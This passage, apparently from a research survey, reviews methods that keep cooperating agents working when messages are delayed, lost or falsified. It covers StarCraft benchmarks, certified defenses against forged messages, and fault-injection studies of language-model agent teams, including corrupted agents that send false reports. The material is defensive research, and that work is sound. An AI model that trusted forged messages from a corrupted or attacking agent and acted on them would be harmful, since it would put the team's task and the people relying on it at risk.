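Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$'s intentions and $\Delta t$ is the age of the message. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, a message five steps old has 59 percent of its original weight.

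Song and colleagues trained with no delay and then tested delays of three and five steps, so all the delayed tests were outside training. On six maps of the combat game StarCraft II, CoDe had the best or second-best win rate at both delays. Results on two of the maps show how much its advantage varies:

| Map and delay | CoDe | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 2s3z_vs_1ul, 3 steps | 89.3% | 43.1% |
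| 2s3z_vs_1ul, 5 steps | 87.3% | 32.8% |
| 1o_2r_vs_4r, 3 steps | 60.8% | 63.1% |
| 1o_2r_vs_4r, 5 steps | 52.3% | 55.1% |

CoDe also did well when delays varied from message to message. In that setting, removing the weighting by intention lowered the win rate on one map from 62.1 to 35.6 percent, while removing the discount for age lowered it only to 58.5 percent. The method performs poorly with longer delays because it predicts only a limited number of future actions.

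These tests still simplify real networks. *Learning To Communicate Over An Unknown Shared Network* (2025) criticizes earlier work on delay for assuming that it is known and fixed in advance, and notes that most studies of learned communication use only simulators.

### Estimating what a teammate would have sent

An agent can also predict the observations it doesn't receive. In MARO, a method by Santos and colleagues, a network learns during training how all the agents' observations change from one step to the next. Each agent runs its own copy and uses the predictions to replace missing observations. This resembles imaginary play, but the model comes from training data instead of a known joint policy. Santos and colleagues let every message through at the first step, so their agents always start with correct information.

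Prediction errors matter more at some moments than at others. Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss*, therefore give more weight in training to transitions that follow good decisions. The weight is proportional to

$$\max(0,\; 1 + \lambda \hat A)$$

where $\hat A$ estimates how much better an action was than the policy's average and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. With $\lambda = 1$, a transition with $\hat A = 1$ counts twice as much as an average one, and one with $\hat A = -1$ doesn't count at all.

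Kafadar and colleagues trained with every message arriving and tested with independent losses, up to total silence. In HearSee, the scores were:

| Messages that arrive | Standard MARO | Weighted version |
|---|---|---|
| All | −24.4 | −24.3 |
| 20% | −35.9 | −26.3 |
| None | −102.6 | −37.5 |

The weighted version also did better on two of the other four tasks. It brought no improvement on the remaining two, but the standard version performed almost as well there when messages stopped, so there was little to improve. The tests cover at most four agents and no bursts of losses. They also don't measure a possible drawback of the weighting. Because training ignores bad decisions, the predictor could be inaccurate when a teammate makes them.

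Agents may not need retraining to benefit from estimates. *Decoupled Delay Compensation* (Mednikov and Gal, 2026) adds an estimator to existing policies. The estimator combines a learned model of motion with a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate as measurements arrive. It replaces late or lost observations with current estimates. The gains were largest in unstable tasks and tasks that need close coordination.

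Another option is for each agent to plan a short sequence of actions and revise it whenever messages arrive. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) tests this with four agents that have to avoid one another, and reports that they still reached their goals without collisions when communication was off for 75 percent of an episode. At 95 percent, performance deteriorated, and only one agent finished in the run shown.

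### A guarantee against false messages

The evidence for all these remedies comes from tests. DACOM's theory bounds the error from ignoring delay, but none of the methods, including DACOM, has a proven limit on how far a trained team's performance can fall. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) proves such a limit for a different fault, in which an attacker replaces some of the messages an agent receives.

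In a team of $N$ agents, each agent receives $N-1$ messages per step. Up to $C$ of them may be false, with $C$ less than half of $N-1$, and the agent doesn't know which. During training, the policy acts on a random subset of $k$ messages. After training, the agent runs the policy on every subset of $k$ messages and takes the most common action if actions are discrete, or the median if they are continuous.

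With nine agents, $k=2$ and two false messages, there are 28 pairs of messages. Fifteen pairs contain only true messages, and 13 contain at least one false one. An action with more than 13 votes must therefore have a vote from at least one pair of true messages. If the chosen action has such a vote at every step, the agent's reward is at least the lowest reward the policy could get from random pairs of true messages.

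For continuous actions, truthful subsets must be in the majority:

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac12\binom{N-1}{k}$$

The nine agents satisfy this condition with two false messages, since 15 of the 28 message pairs are truthful, but not with three, since only 10 are. When the condition holds, each component of the action lies between values based on truthful subsets of the messages. Sun and colleagues argue that this is often safe. For example, if truthful messages support driving at 40 or 50 mph, 45 should be safe too.

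But a value between two safe actions isn't always safe. Suppose eight truthful pairs would steer a robot 10 degrees left around a rock and seven would steer it 10 degrees right. If the 13 other pairs would steer it straight, the median is straight ahead, into the rock. The proven reward limit for continuous actions allows for such differences by subtracting an amount that depends on the environment, and that amount may be large here.

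The guarantee holds whatever the software substitutes for a lost message, so it covers any mix of lost and false messages up to $C$ in total. Like a jammer budget, it fails if one cause blocks most messages at once. It needs at least four agents to tolerate even one bad message, and it is weak if the task requires information that only one teammate has. A larger $k$ gives the policy more information but lets each false message affect more subsets.

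Sun and colleagues trained their agents on true messages only and tested them against random and learned attacks. In a food-collecting game with nine agents and an inventory task with ten, their method did about as well with one or two false messages as with none. With three, more than its guarantee covers, it still beat ordinary training and training against an attacker. Under strong attacks, agents trained in either of those ways sometimes did worse than an agent that ignored messages.

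The later paper *IBGP* (2024) offers a different kind of guarantee for agents that have to act together. The agents vote over a random number of rounds, and an attack's probability of success is at most the probability of the most likely number of rounds. If 20 different numbers of rounds are equally likely, that limit is 5 percent.

### Language-model agents

Teams of language-model agents divide up tasks such as programming and web administration, and send one another text instead of positions. Designers usually don't train these teams for a particular channel, so the teams may also handle lost or incomplete messages badly. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected faults into the messages and left the agents and their tools unchanged. They ran 100 tasks with three language models and three ways of organizing the team.

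Under faults, a single chain of agents succeeded 3.3 percent of the time, and a team with a supervisor succeeded 3.2 percent. A chain with a second path, which takes the worker's evidence directly to the agent that makes the final decision, succeeded 53.0 percent of the time. The second path raised success by about 66 percentage points when the normal handoff of this evidence was lost, but made almost no difference when a request was lost before the worker had produced the evidence.

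The 53 percent figure therefore depends on where the researchers put the faults. Five of the six fault types in the main experiment affected the handoff that the second path bypasses. The scoring was also strict, because a correct answer could count as a failure if the required evidence was missing.

As with corrupted reports between robots, the faults that nobody noticed were the hardest to handle. Of the failures with complete records, 20.7 percent gave no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2 percent when part of a message was missing but the rest was still readable, and zero when the final handoff never arrived. In a separate test of protection methods, resending lost requests and removing duplicates fixed about two thirds of the failures, and checking the evidence and fetching it again fixed the rest. Neither method helped when the fault affected every path to the evidence.

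Delays have less predictable effects. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) adds one second either to a message between agents or to a call to the language model. In a two-agent team, the message delay lengthened the run by about 1.3 seconds on average, and the call delay by about 1.05. In ChatDev, a larger programming team, the message delay added 59 seconds on average and the call delay 48, but the medians were 6.6 and 13.9. A few very slow runs raised the ChatDev averages so much that those averages don't establish which delay is worse.

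Tests of faulty agents can measure the effect of bad actions as well as bad messages. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) has language models play a game that rewards acting together, and reverses both the reports and the actions of some agents. Average payoffs fall from nearly 4.0 to between 2.0 and 2.4 when many agents are corrupted. Part of this fall comes directly from the reversed actions and would occur even if the honest agents ignored every message.

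*MIRROR* (2026) defends against an attacker who controls some of the message routes. It sends copies of each message along several routes and accepts the content only if enough copies agree. It does not protect against a corrupted sender, because all the copies then carry the same false message.
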